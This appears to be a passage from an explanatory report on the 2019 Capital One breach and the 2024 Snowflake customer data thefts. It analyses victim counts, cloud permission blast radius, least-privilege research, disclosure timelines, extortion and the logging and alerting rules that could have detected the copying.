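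The indictment gives a third date, November 2023, as the latest the conspiracy could have begun. A conspiracy starts when people agree to commit a crime, so the months before April could include collecting passwords or writing FROSTBITE. That explains the November date fairly well but the February date less well, because the department's sentence describes breaking in, not preparing to.

The evidence still favors April as the start of the copying. The earliest login dated in the indictment is from 14 April, the same day as in Mandiant's timeline. The department's own release also quotes an official who says that police arrested Moucka "just six months after these breaches began". Canadian police arrested him on 30 October, six months after the end of April. A break-in may have happened in February, but nothing prosecutors have published identifies one.

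Based on the dates in the indictment, the group did its copying in about seven weeks. The last dated access to a victim's instance was on 1 June. The later entries concern extortion, attempts to sell the data and transfers of files the group already had, so October is a poor end date for the copying.

### What does "165" count?

Some of the 165 organisations that Mandiant and Snowflake had warned by June 2024 may not have lost any data. The group might have had a working password at an organisation and never exported anything, or it might have copied the whole customer database.

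Some news outlets soon used the number more loosely. iTnews kept to the original meaning and wrote that 165 organisations "may have been exposed". But SiliconANGLE wrote that the campaign had targeted at least 165, and SecurityWeek wrote that the group had targeted "hundreds of organizations worldwide".

The October 2024 indictment alleges that the group obtained data from the Snowflake instances of at least 10 organisations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Connor Riley Moucka and John Erin Binns* (2025), a letter to victims, repeated that figure in November 2025. Nine months later, the release on the guilty plea raised it to at least 165.

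Prosecutors probably adopted the list of warned organisations and now describe everyone on it as compromised, since a fresh count would be unlikely to match exactly the number Mandiant published in June 2024. The release is also inconsistent, giving "at least 165", "over 165" and "over 150" in different places. However, the investigation may have grown in between, and the department attributes the new figure to court documents, so Moucka may have accepted it in his plea.

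The better-supported count of organisations that lost data is at least 10, and the true number is probably higher.

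## Why could a single identity read so much?

Thompson and the group that stole from Snowflake's customers could copy only the data their stolen credentials had permission to read. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can read or change after taking over an identity. In a data theft, the relevant part is the data the identity can read.

### Working out a blast radius

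A stored file is within an identity's blast radius if the identity has permission to read the file and to use the key that decrypts it. A thief who doesn't already know the file's name usually also needs permission to list file names. Many identities can also take on other roles, which adds everything those roles can read to the blast radius.

Suppose a small bank runs a firewall with its own role and keeps three buckets, which hold the firewall's logs, pictures for the website, and card applications from 10 million people. The role's policy, which is its list of permissions, lets it read from "\*", a wildcard that stands for every bucket. Anyone who steals the role's credentials can therefore read all 10 million applications. If an administrator replaces the asterisk with the name of the log bucket, the firewall works as before, but someone who steals the credentials can read only the logs.

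| What the firewall's role may do | Logs | Pictures | Card applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every bucket | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Read every bucket, but not use the key for the applications | Readable | Readable | Safe |
| Read the log bucket only | Readable | Safe | Safe |
| Read the log bucket only, and take on a backup role that reads every bucket | Readable | Readable | Readable |

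The last row is easy to miss in a review, because the firewall's own policy names only one bucket. A wildcard also covers buckets that don't exist yet. If the bank later adds a fourth bucket for mortgage applications, the role in the first row can read it without anyone changing the policy.

When the storage service manages the encryption keys, a role with permission to read a file can get its decrypted contents. *New Class Action Over 2019 Capital One Data Breach* quotes a lawsuit that put it this way: "one key unlocks both sets of doors". A customer that controls its own keys can withhold them from a role, as in the second row, and the storage service then won't return the file.

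### Why did a firewall have access to credit applications?

A web application firewall might load its settings from storage and save its logs there, but neither task involves reading credit card applications. The role also appears to have had no regular work in those buckets, since the logs Martini describes show that it did not normally list them. Nothing in his complaint points to a legitimate use of the files.

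It is less clear how much the role could read. Krebs on Security and Martini differ on whether it could open every bucket. Thompson's list of bucket names doesn't resolve this, because AWS gives any role that is allowed to list buckets the names of all the buckets in the account, including those the role can't open.

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026), a study of cloud permissions discussed below, states that wildcards exposed the bank's 700 buckets. This is plausible, since few administrators would type out hundreds of names, but Martini's account doesn't mention a wildcard.

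The public record also doesn't explain who gave the role these permissions, or when. Krebs on Security says only that the firewall had too many "for whatever reason". According to CRN, AWS security chief Stephen Schmidt wrote to Senator Wyden that the bank had set permissions "likely broader than intended". Amazon had an interest in saying so, and the word "likely" suggests that Schmidt was guessing what the bank had intended.

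In *A Technical Analysis of the Capital One Cloud Misconfiguration Breach*, Josh Stella (2019) offers several guesses, which he labels as speculation. Stella, a former AWS employee who had co-founded a cloud security company, re-enacted parts of the attack in a test account. He notes that teams often "borrow" an existing role for a new server, so the server in the breach may not have been a firewall, despite the role's name. It may also have been left over from development work and forgotten.

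Stella's third possibility is that the server's original role could not read the data and Thompson swapped it for one that could. Stella made such a swap in his test account with a single command. At Capital One, it would have required a different mistake by the bank, letting a server change its own role. The complaint better fits the simpler explanation that the original role already had access. The first of Thompson's three commands fetched the credentials of a role that could read the data, and Martini doesn't report any swap. Stella also writes that one command would have been enough if the role already had access.

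### What do the 200 credentials and 30 thefts show?

Thompson's other victims allow a rough comparison with Capital One. Judge Forrest writes in the appeals court's opinion that Thompson got credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30, or about 15%. Thompson copied data only "if the credentials permitted", so the other 85% may have limited what their roles could read, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

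Tight permissions probably explain part of the gap. But some organisations may have had nothing in their storage, and Thompson may have looked at others' bucket names and lost interest. She also had reason to be selective because she was running out of places to put the data. "I gotta find somewhere to store it," she wrote in a June 2019 chat that Martini reproduces, and Forrest notes that she looked into additional storage. She may have wanted other victims mainly for their computing power. To mine cryptocurrency in a victim's account, she needed a role that could create servers, whether or not it could read files.

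She would have copied data from 15% of the 200 roles whether only 30 could read data and she copied from all of them, or 150 could and she ignored 120. Telling these cases apart would require the policies of all 200 roles, which the opinion doesn't describe.

At least 30 organisations had a server that an outsider could trick into giving up credentials for a role that could read stored data. Some of these roles may not have had excess permissions, because some servers need to read storage. A web shop's server, for example, has to fetch product pictures. Thompson found the 200 organisations by looking for a particular mistake, so they weren't a random sample.

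### What a Snowflake login can reach

Snowflake attaches permissions to roles, and an administrator gives each user one or more roles. To read a table, a role needs permission to use the database and the schema (a named group of tables) that contain it, and permission to select from the table itself. Snowflake decrypts the data for any query that passes these checks.

Roles can include other roles. If an administrator grants a "payroll reader" role to the "finance" role, everyone with the finance role can read the payroll. An attacker who steals a login can read everything that its roles, and the roles inside them, can read.

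How much data a user can read depends on their job. An analyst at a supermarket chain might have a role that can read every sales table, because she can't know in advance which ones she will need next week. Administrators can also let a role read all future tables in a schema, which has the same effect as the wildcard in the bank example. A service login belongs to a program instead of a person. A program that refreshes the company's dashboards every night needs to read every table they use, which may be more than any single analyst can read.

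An administrator with Snowflake's top role, ACCOUNTADMIN, can reach the most data. She can grant herself access to tables she couldn't read before, so a thief with her login could do the same.

Many of these permissions are justified, unlike the firewall's access to credit applications. For instance, an analyst who studies network traffic at a phone company may well need to query a table of call and text records like the one the group took from AT&T. She would rarely need to download the whole table, but permission to select from it doesn't by itself limit how many rows she can retrieve.

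A role in one customer's instance gives no access to another's, but a contractor's infected laptop can expose logins at several companies. If the contractor's job is to set up databases, she may have an administrator role at every one of them. The thief then gets all the access those logins provide. Each client can reduce only the access it granted, and may not know that the contractor has other clients.

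### How common are excess permissions?

After Thompson's conviction, Dark Reading's *Capital One Breach Conviction Exposes Scale of Cloud Entitlement Risk* described excessive privileges as common in many cloud environments. Yeboah-Duako and Datta of the University of Massachusetts Amherst have since measured excessive privileges in 789 applications.

The applications run on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, when triggered. In October 2025, the researchers collected the code from public GitHub projects, choosing applications whose code included their permission policies. They built a program, PrivLess, that finds every call to a cloud service in the source code, looks up the permission each call needs, and compares those permissions with the ones the developer granted.

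They found excess permissions in 47.7% of the applications. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. The averages were far more extreme, at about 680 granted and 2.4 needed, because a single wildcard can stand for hundreds of permissions. (The paper's introduction gives lower averages, but only these match its totals.)

According to the paper, developers could remove 99.65% of all the permissions in the sample, but that figure mostly reflects a minority of applications. The 184 applications that used a wildcard for the permitted operations, such as "every storage operation", had about 98% of the permissions in the sample, so the median is a better guide to a typical application.

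Wildcards for the data itself, like the one in the bank example, were much more common. Of the 789 applications, 630 used one, and 354 had a permission that covered every resource in the account. Some of these were necessary because certain AWS operations don't accept anything narrower.

The researchers also counted permissions that could help an attacker gain more permissions, for instance by taking on another role. Developers had granted such permissions in 93 applications, but only 19 needed them.

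Some of the excess permissions exist because functions share a policy. In 699 of the applications, every function had the same permissions. One of them, a task manager, has five functions that create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks. Each function needs one permission, but the shared policy gives it six, so an attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could also delete them.

PrivLess misses calls that go through some third-party code, which can make a necessary permission look excessive. To compensate, it keeps some permissions whose use it can't detect, so it may leave excessive ones in place.

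The researchers checked the results by running several applications with only the permissions that PrivLess classified as necessary. In a simulated AWS environment, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before. Across all their tests, they found one function that the reduced permissions had actually broken, because of a call through third-party code. On AWS itself, they could confirm only 21 of the 31, mainly because of deployment problems unrelated to the permissions.

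The sample is a bigger limitation. Many of the public projects on GitHub are probably demonstrations or hobby work, whose authors have little to protect. A bank with a security team may do better, although it also has far more roles to manage.

### Why least privilege is hard to keep up

The standard advice is to follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its work requires. Developers with deadlines have good reason to grant more, because a missing permission makes the application fail and brings complaints the same day, while an unnecessary one causes no harm until an attacker uses it, which may never happen.

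It is also hard to find out which permissions are necessary. AWS has hundreds of services. Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that no cloud provider publishes a complete list of the permissions each operation needs. They had to combine six methods to extract this information from Amazon's software and documentation, and still call their list a best effort. Rich Mogull, the founder of a cloud security company, told Krebs on Security in 2019 that software developers, who may know little about security, often handle a company's move to the cloud.

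Even a policy that fits at first can become too broad. One application in the study still had permissions for an image recognition service that its code never called. Another had 570 permissions, but 517 of them were for a tool that installs new versions of software, and the application didn't need those permissions while running.

Sometimes the cloud provider changes the permissions. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service. AWS had intended the policy to allow access only to descriptions of customers' data. A customer that had checked the policy in November would have had to check it again to notice the change.

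### What access analysis tools can infer

Some tools look for excess permissions by checking an identity's past activity. After the Capital One theft, Amazon recommended its own, Access Advisor. It shows when a role last used its permissions, so an administrator can consider removing any that have gone unused for months.

Whether this would have helped Capital One depends on how detailed the report was. If the firewall's role had never used S3, a report on each service would have shown that before March 2019. But if the firewall saved its logs in S3, the same report would have shown S3 in regular use, giving the administrator no reason to look further. She would have needed a report on each bucket to see that the firewall never read the credit applications.

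Past use is also an imperfect guide to which permissions a role needs. A role that restores backups after a disaster may go unused for years, and removing its permissions would cause trouble when the backups are needed. Yeboah-Duako and Datta similarly point out that tools that work from logs miss any part of a program that hasn't run yet. PrivLess avoids this problem by reading the code, but it needs access to the code.

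Administrators can also mistake misuse for legitimate need. After 22 March 2019, a report on the activity of the firewall's role would have included Thompson's copying, and an administrator who didn't recognise it might have concluded that the firewall needed to read those files.

A tool also cannot determine what access the customer intended to grant. Banking Dive quotes Schmidt as saying that only customers know "what they intended with resources under their control". The argument suited Amazon, but it is correct. A tool can report that a firewall can read credit applications, but someone at the bank has to decide whether it should. The same tool would find no access to remove for an analyst who queries the customer table every day.

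## How did the victims find out?

No victim that has described its discovery in any detail says its own monitoring detected the theft. Capital One learned of it from an outsider's email, 117 days after Thompson began copying its files. While thieves were still copying AT&T's call records, the company heard that someone claimed to have them. Most of the other companies have said when they found out, but not how.

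The best evidence of how the victims found out is in securities filings and in the letters companies send to people whose data was stolen. Companies have to get the dates right, but they also write these documents with lawsuits in mind, and some of the wording is vague.

### Thompson's messages and the email to Capital One

The GitHub file that linked Thompson's name to the theft dated from 21 April 2019, a month after the copying. The bank seems to have known nothing about it for the next 87 days.

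In June, Thompson sent unsolicited private messages on Twitter to Kat Valentine, who worked in cybersecurity. According to Judge Forrest's opinion for the appeals court, the messages included links to the stolen data and threats to distribute it. Forrest writes that Thompson had decided to "dox" herself, meaning to publicly reveal her identity as the thief. Valentine reported the theft to Capital One.

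Capital One had an email address for reporting security problems. On 17 July 2019, someone wrote to it: "There appears to be some leaked s3 data of yours in someone's github/gist." The Los Angeles Times' *Tipster's email led to arrest in massive Capital One breach* (2019) quotes the email but does not name the sender.

Valentine very probably wrote the email. Forrest doesn't date Valentine's report, but writes that the FBI arrested Thompson less than two weeks after the bank called. That fits the email, which arrived 12 days before the arrest. Capital One also credited an "external security researcher", according to the law firm Willkie (2019). If the email was Valentine's, at least 17 days passed between Thompson's messages and the report. Forrest doesn't explain the gap, but a stranger who claims to have a large bank's records is easy to dismiss as a show-off, and Valentine may have needed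 time to check the claim.

The email pointed to a list of commands and bucket names, so the bank still had to establish whether anyone had copied its customers' records, which took two days. According to Courthouse News, Capital One said it discovered the theft on 19 July and immediately went to law enforcement. On 29 July the FBI searched Thompson's home and arrested her, and the bank announced the theft the same day.

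Capital One confirmed the theft quickly once someone told it where to look, and its logs still held the evidence from March. For 117 days, the bank had no reason to look. Thompson gave it one by posting the file under her own name and then telling a security professional about the theft. If she had kept quiet, the bank might have found the theft later in another way, but nothing in the public record suggests that it was about to.

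Her other victims may have learned even later. When FBI agents searched the devices from her home, they found files that referred to Capital One and other organisations she might have broken into. At least 29 organisations besides the bank had lost data, and some of them probably heard about it from investigators.

### How Mandiant traced the Snowflake thefts

In April 2024 Mandiant learned of some stolen database records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant finds 165 Snowflake customers were targeted in hacking campaign* (2024). Mandiant later traced the records to one organisation's Snowflake instance. (Stolen tables often reveal their source because they contain a company's own customer numbers and product names.) It told the organisation, which then hired Mandiant to investigate.

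At that point, Mandiant was dealing with one customer. In May it found that several others had also lost data and contacted Snowflake. Snowflake says it first learned of the activity on 23 May, and it told the public on 30 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By 10 June, the two companies had warned roughly 165 organisations.

Mandiant has a standing programme for such warnings. An unexpected email about a data breach can look like a scam, so Google Cloud's *Mandiant Victim Notification Program* gives an address where recipients can check that a warning is genuine. The page also offers Google Cloud's monitoring and incident response services. The warnings can bring in business, as the first one in this campaign did, but that is no reason to doubt them.

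A programme like this depends on stolen data turning up somewhere. If the group had kept the records to itself, Mandiant would have had nothing to trace in April, and the customers would have had to find the thefts in their own logs.

The warnings also took time to have an effect. Prosecutors allege that the group had access to a healthcare company's instance from 24 May, the day after Snowflake says it learned of the campaign, to 1 June, two days after the public announcement.

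### What each company disclosed

The table compares Capital One with five Snowflake customers. The dates come from the companies' filings and notices, or from press reports of them, except the date of Capital One's theft, which comes from logs the company gave the FBI.

| Company | Theft or access began | Company learned | Days until it learned | First public notice | Days from learning to notice |
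|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 14 April 2024 | 19 April | 5 | 12 July | 84 |
| Santander | 17 April 2024 | 10 May | 23 | 14 May | 4 |
| Advance Auto Parts | 14 April 2024 | 23 May | 39 | 14 June | 22 |
| Neiman Marcus | 14 April 2024 | 24 May | 40 | Date unclear | Unclear |
| Live Nation (Ticketmaster) | 2 April 2024 | 20 May | 48 | 31 May | 11 |
| Capital One | 22 March 2019 | 17 July | 117 | 29 July | 12 |

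All five Snowflake customers learned of the theft sooner than Capital One did. The group that stole their data wanted ransoms and had to tell its victims about the theft, so the earlier discovery doesn't mean these customers were watching more closely.

**AT&T** is the only one of the five to say where its information came from. It wrote in its *Form 8-K* (2024), which American listed companies use to report important events to investors, that it learned on 19 April that "a threat actor claimed" to have copied its call logs. It did not say whether the thief contacted it directly or someone else passed on the claim. The dates are consistent with AT&T being the unnamed customer that Mandiant warned.

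The thieves kept copying AT&T's data until 25 April, six days after the company heard of the claim. AT&T said it started its incident response immediately but didn't explain why the copying continued. One possible reason is that a company can learn from such a claim which data was stolen, but not which login the thief used. A phone company may keep copies of its call records in several systems, and it has to find the one the thief is copying from before it can shut the thief out.

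**Live Nation**, which owns Ticketmaster, comes closest to saying that it discovered the theft itself. Its *Form 8-K* (2024) states that on 20 May the company "identified unauthorized activity within a third-party cloud database environment". It could have done so through its own alarms or after a call from someone else. If Snowflake is right that it knew nothing until three days later, a warning could not have come from Snowflake. It could have come from Mandiant, which was finding further victims that month.

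Ticketmaster's *Notice of Data Breach* dates the activity from 2 April to 18 May. The start date is 12 days before both the first activity in Mandiant's timeline and the first login in the indictment. Unless Ticketmaster included harmless activity, the campaign began earlier than either source shows. Ticketmaster also told customers that it had since increased its alerting, which suggests that its earlier alerts had not been enough.

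**Advance Auto Parts**, a chain of car parts shops, described what happened on 23 May in two ways. It told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2024) that it "identified" unauthorized activity that day, in a sentence almost identical to one Live Nation had used two weeks earlier. But it wrote in its July letters to the people affected, attached to its *Notice of Data Event* (2024), that it "learned that, like many other companies," it had suffered a break-in.

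A company can't tell from its own logs that thieves have robbed many others. The second description therefore suggests that somebody told Advance Auto Parts, most likely Snowflake or Mandiant, and 23 May is the day Snowflake says it became aware of the thefts. Advance may instead have added the mention of other companies with hindsight, because those thefts were widely known by July. Still, the two descriptions show that "identified" in a securities filing, including Live Nation's, is weak evidence that the company's own monitoring worked.

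**Neiman Marcus**, a chain of luxury department stores, told Maine's attorney general that it discovered the theft on 24 May, according to Chain Store Age's *Data breach affects over 60,000 Neiman Marcus customers*. In its letter to customers, Neiman Marcus Group wrote only that it "learned" of the access in May. The discovery came a day after Snowflake's, which again makes a warning from Snowflake or Mandiant the likeliest source. (The stolen data included gift card numbers, so Neiman Marcus is probably the retailer in the indictment.)

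**Santander** announced on 14 May that it had "recently" become aware of unauthorized access to a database, but did not say how it found out (Santander, 2024). The Record reported that the bank later told regulators it had learned of the breach on 10 May and believed it had begun on 17 April. The breach affected 12,786 employees in the United States. The start date and the American staff both match the indictment's description of a European company, where prosecutors say the group's access ended on 8 May.

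If that company is Santander, the bank learned of the theft two days after the thieves' last known visit. Live Nation also made its discovery two days after the last activity that Ticketmaster reported. The gap would make sense if the thieves finished copying the data and then sent a demand. But neither company mentions a demand, and with only two cases, the match could easily be a coincidence.

Arghire, writing for SecurityWeek, lists Allstate, Anheuser-Busch, Mitsubishi, Progressive and State Farm among the companies named as potential victims. Being named doesn't establish that they lost data, or when they learned of a theft, so the count below covers only the six companies in the first table.

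| How the company first learned | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Its own monitoring, stated plainly | 0 | None |
| A report from an outsider | 1 | Capital One |
| A thief's claim to have the data | 1 | AT&T |
| An advert for the stolen data | 0 | None |
| Not stated, but probably a warning from Snowflake or Mandiant | 2 | Advance Auto Parts, Neiman Marcus |
| Not stated | 2 | Live Nation, Santander |

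None of the six companies clearly discovered the theft through monitoring, but the sample is small and leaves out companies that stopped the thieves at the login page, since they would have had nothing to announce. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often monitoring works.

### From private knowledge to public notice

The victims already knew about the thefts when their data was advertised for sale. Live Nation had known for a week when someone offered its data on 27 May, and Advance Auto Parts had known for 12 days when its data went on sale on 4 June.

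The companies may have gone public sooner because of the adverts. Live Nation filed its report four days after the advert, and Advance Auto Parts ten days after. Advance Auto Parts had another reason for its timing, though. It could not say whose data the stolen files contained until it finished reviewing them on 10 June, four days before it filed.

The people affected found out later than investors did. Advance Auto Parts began sending letters on 10 July, 48 days after it learned of the theft. Advance Auto Parts and Ticketmaster both told customers that law enforcement had not delayed the notice.

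### Why did AT&T wait until July?

AT&T took 84 days to tell the public, much longer than the others, because the Justice Department twice decided that it should wait.

An American listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. A company can therefore know about a theft for weeks before the four days begin. AT&T learned of the claim on 19 April but gave 6 May as the date of the event on its form, presumably because it judged the theft to be material that day. If so, its report was due on 10 May.

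The rules allow a delay if the Justice Department finds that publication would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The department found such a risk on 9 May, a day before the apparent deadline, and again on 5 June. AT&T reported the theft on 12 July. Live Nation and Advance Auto Parts used a different part of the form, "Other Events", which has no such deadline. Live Nation wrote that it did not expect a material impact.

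The grounds in AT&T's case were national security, according to *AT&T discloses information to SEC on cyber incident* (Friedman, 2024). AT&T's filing doesn't describe the risk, but its description of the stolen data makes the concern easy to understand. The records listed which numbers had been in contact and how often, and some identified the phone mast that handled the call. They contained no names, but AT&T acknowledged that public websites can often link a number to a person. Someone with the records and an official's phone number could see whom the official had called over six months, and sometimes roughly from where.

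Secrecy may also have helped the police. AT&T said in July that it understood at least one person had been apprehended. But the secrecy left nearly all of its mobile customers unaware for almost three months that a thief had a list of their contacts.

### Ransom demands and forum sales

Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer for consulting, said the group extorted its victims and advertised their data on criminal forums. A seller called "Sp1d3r" offered Neiman Marcus's data for $150,000 and complained that the company had refused to pay to protect its customers, according to CPO Magazine's *Texas Luxury Retailer Neiman Marcus Confirms a Snowflake-Related Data Breach*. Such an advert can also serve as a threat, and other victims deciding whether to pay could read it.

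The asking prices were low for the amount of data. Ticketmaster's data was listed for $500,000, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *Ticketmaster Scalped by Data Breach*, which is less than a tenth of a cent per person if the data really covered 560 million people. BeyondMachines (2024), a small security site, reports an asking price of $1.5 million for Advance Auto Parts' data. Buyers may have paid less, or there may have been no buyers.

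The group collected over $2.5 million in ransoms from its victims, according to the Justice Department. The Record's *Canadian man pleads guilty to Snowflake hacks that led to 165 breaches* reports that Moucka made another $495,000, about a fifth as much, by advertising data on forums. A company that loses millions of addresses has more reason to pay for them than a stranger does, because it faces lawsuits and angry customers as soon as they become public, while the stranger has to find a use for them.

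Only a few victims seem to have paid a ransom. The Thai government agency ETDA lists a news report from November 2024 that three victims paid a total of $2.5 million. If that is right, the rest of the roughly 165 organisations that Mandiant and Snowflake warned paid nothing. Many of them may never have received a demand.

AT&T may have been one of the three. The Mozilla Foundation's timeline of the theft lists, under 17 May 2024, a hacker's claim that AT&T had paid $373,646. The hacker reportedly belonged to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for selling stolen data. AT&T did not mention a payment in its filing, and the hacker's claim is poor evidence. The exact amount makes it somewhat more plausible but does not prove it.

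The ransoms were also a small part of what the thefts cost. The Record reports that the victims lost about $9.5 million, according to court documents. This looks too low for a campaign with 165 victims, because it averages less than $60,000 each. Advance Auto Parts alone expected to spend about $3 million in a single quarter, roughly the share its insurance would not cover. The court figure probably includes only some of the victims or some of their costs.

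### Repeat extortion and the promise to delete

A company that pays a ransom for stolen data gets a promise that the thief will delete it. The thief may send evidence, such as a recording of the files being erased, but could still have another copy on a different server.

The victims had particular reason to worry about extra copies. Mandiant saw the group store stolen data with several hosting companies and on Mega, and more than one person was involved. Even if the member who negotiated the ransom deleted his own copies, he could not guarantee that no one else had any.

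At least one victim received a second demand. The Justice Department says Moucka extorted the victim again by threatening to disclose more of its data, and that he used stolen data about a government officer and a former officer's family. The department didn't name the victim. Call records could have served for such a threat, but so could several other kinds of data the group had taken.

Cameron Wagenius, an American soldier and one of Moucka's admitted partners, also re-extorted victims, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Immediately after Moucka's arrest at the end of October 2024, Wagenius posted on hacker forums what he claimed were the AT&T call logs of Donald Trump, by then president-elect, and Vice President Kamala Harris. If AT&T did pay in May and the logs were genuine, at least one copy of the data remained after the payment. Both points are uncertain but plausible, since Wagenius later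 pleaded guilty to extorting AT&T.

Moucka changed nicknames frequently and sometimes used several at once, so breaking a promise to delete stolen data under one name would have done little harm to his credibility under the next. Extortionists who use one name for years arguably have a stronger business reason to delete the data, because cheating companies that pay makes it harder to persuade the next one.

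Paying may still have delayed the records' publication. In July 2024, AT&T said it did not believe the call records were publicly available, which would fit with the payment having worked. But thieves who still hoped to sell the records, or to demand more money for them, would also have kept them off the public internet.

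## Why did monitoring raise no alarm?

Both thefts left records. Capital One's logs held Thompson's commands from March 2019, and Snowflake kept a history of the queries that the group ran on its customers' databases. But records trigger an alert only if somebody has written a rule to pick out suspicious entries, and somebody then has to respond to the alert.

### What each kind of monitoring could see

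Many companies watch for data theft at the edge of their own network, where a sensor can flag an unusually large upload. Such sensors could not detect the copying in either case, because the data went straight from the cloud platform to the thieves' computers.

Part of Thompson's attack passed through a machine that the bank controlled. According to Martini, Capital One's logs showed connections to the firewall's server from Tor and from IPredator, her VPN service. But public web servers receive strange requests all the time, and most don't lead to a breach. The cloud platforms' own logs were a better place to look for the theft.

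AWS records requests in a service called CloudTrail, which divides them into management events and data events. Creating or deleting a bucket is a management event, and reading a file is a data event. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail logs requests about buckets by default, and customers can view the last 90 days of these records. It logs reads of individual files only if the customer turns this on and pays extra.

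Reads are far more frequent, and AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* warns that a busy bucket can quickly produce thousands of log entries. AWS's security guidance *WKLD.07* still advises customers to log reads for any bucket with sensitive data. The same default applies to a bucket that holds model weights.

The defaults appear to have been the same in 2019. An older AWS guide, with sample log entries from February of that year, says CloudTrail logged requests to list buckets by default but logged file reads only if the customer turned that on. With the default settings, Capital One would have had a record of Thompson listing its buckets but not of the files she copied.

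Capital One evidently kept more than the default 90-day history, because it could tell the FBI how often the firewall's role had opened a particular file over more than six months. When the tip arrived in mid-July, it also still had the log entries for Thompson's bucket listings on 22 March. If the 90-day limit already applied in 2019, those entries would have left the default history around 20 June.

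Snowflake's default records are more detailed. The login history lists login attempts, the query history holds the text of each command, and the access history shows which tables and columns a query read. According to Snowflake's *Account Usage*, entries can take up to three hours to appear, and Snowflake keeps these histories for a year. Snowflake's *QUERY_HISTORY view* mentions another version of the query history that has no delay but goes back only seven days.

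Customers have to read these histories themselves, and some can't. The access history requires Snowflake's Enterprise Edition or higher, according to Panther, which sells security monitoring software. An administrator also has to grant access to the histories. If a company's data team runs Snowflake, the security team may not be able to read them until someone thinks to ask.

The limits were much the same around the time of the thefts. Snowflake's December 2024 documentation listed the same delays and one-year limit, and Mandiant's June 2024 guide also relied on a year of records.

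A delay of a few hours would have made little difference at AT&T, where the copying went on, with breaks, from 14 to 25 April. The one-year limit on the login history could matter more, because any logins made with the oldest stolen passwords before June 2023 would no longer have been in the history when Mandiant and Snowflake sent their warnings in 2024.

| Record | What it could show of the theft | Available by default? | How long it lasts |
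|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the company's own network | Nothing of the copying | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| CloudTrail management events | The firewall's role listing the buckets | Yes | 90 days, or longer if the customer saves them |
| CloudTrail data events | Each file that the role read | No, and they cost extra | As long as the customer keeps them |
| Snowflake login history | The user, address and program behind each login | Yes, to administrators | One year |
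| Snowflake query history | The text of the export commands | Yes, to administrators | One year |
| Snowflake access history | The tables and columns that each query read | Only in the more expensive editions | One year |

### The difference between a log and an alarm

Logs can show what happened and when, but nobody reads them until they have a reason to look, such as a suspected theft.

Capital One's logs worked well for investigating the theft, which the bank confirmed within two days of the tip. Securosis, a security research firm, thought the bank had probably used CloudTrail, where a single role's commands are easy to find. The firm argued that the investigation was faster than it could have been on traditional infrastructure, partly because an attacker who takes over a server can switch off that server's logs but not CloudTrail.

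CloudTrail does not log file reads by default, so Securosis overstates its coverage when it writes that CloudTrail captures everything that touches Amazon's interfaces. Securosis's broader point still holds for Capital One, because the bank had the records it needed.

The logs recorded suspicious activity on at least four days: 12 March, 22 March, 19 April and 21 April. The activity on any of those days could have set off an alarm. According to Amazon's older guide, customers can send CloudTrail's entries to CloudWatch, a monitoring service, and receive an email when a particular request occurs. The bank has not said whether it had any such alarm on the firewall's role.

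### Two rules for the firewall's role

A hypothetical bank's programs read about 50 terabytes a day from its cloud storage, and the total varies by around 10%. The security team sets an alarm at 60 terabytes so that ordinary days don't trigger it.

A thief then copies 30 gigabytes, roughly the amount the FBI suspected Thompson of taking. That raises the day's total from 50 terabytes to 50.03, an increase of 0.06%. To set off the alarm on an average day, the thief would have to copy 10 terabytes, more than 300 times as much. If the team lowered the threshold to 50.03 terabytes, the alarm would go off on almost half of ordinary days.

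A different rule, regardless of volume, sends an alert whenever the firewall's role is used to list buckets. Capital One's firewall role was not normally used this way, so the rule would have caused few false alarms. It would have fired on 22 March, at Thompson's first request for the list. CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service, recorded these requests by default, so the rule would have needed no extra logging.

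| | Total volume above 60 terabytes | Firewall's role lists the buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Quiet | Quiet |
| Day of a 30-gigabyte theft | Quiet | Fires at the first request |
| What the team must know beforehand | How much the whole bank reads | What the firewall's role normally does |
| How a thief could avoid it | Copy less than 10 terabytes a day | Use bucket names learned elsewhere |

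The alert might not have saved much of the data, because the copying may have taken less than an hour. But if the bank had investigated even the next morning, it could have discovered the theft in March instead of July and repaired the firewall before Thompson returned in April.

This rule is easy to write after the fact, but a bank with thousands of roles can't predict every odd request that each one might make. It could instead use a more general rule, for example an alert whenever a machine's role makes a kind of request it has never made before. That would also have caught the listing, without anyone having to think of bucket lists in particular. But a software update can change what a machine does, so the general rule would produce more false alarms.

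The source address, which CloudTrail entries include, was another clue. The temporary credentials belonged to a server in Amazon's cloud, so any request that used them from a Tor relay was suspicious. A bank could apply this test to many of its servers without studying what each one does, although it would first have to list the addresses its servers legitimately use.

### A rule for stolen Snowflake logins

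A person's login is harder to monitor than a firewall's role because people are less predictable. Suppose an analyst at an Ohio supermarket chain normally logs in from the office through Snowflake's website. One night, her account logs in from Romania through DBeaver, a database program she has never used, and exports the entire customer table.

Each of these events can have an innocent explanation:

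| Sign | Common harmless cause | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| Login from a new country | A business trip, or a VPN | Connected through commercial VPNs and, prosecutors allege, a computer in Washington State |
| New client program | A new laptop, or a colleague's recommendation | Used DBeaver and its own program, but also Snowflake's standard ones |
| Export of a whole table | A backup, or a move to another system | Copied tables into compressed files and downloaded them |

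Suppose the chain has 500 Snowflake users. On a typical day, five log in from a new country, five try a new program and ten export a whole table. Alerting on each sign separately would produce 20 alerts a day, nearly all false.

The chain could instead send an alert only when the same user shows all three signs on the same day. If the signs were unrelated, each user's daily chance of a false alarm would be 1% × 1% × 2%, or two in a million. With 500 users, that is about one false alarm every thousand days. In reality the signs are related, since an employee who moves abroad may also get a new laptop and copy her old data onto it. So there would be more false alarms, but still far fewer than 20 a day.

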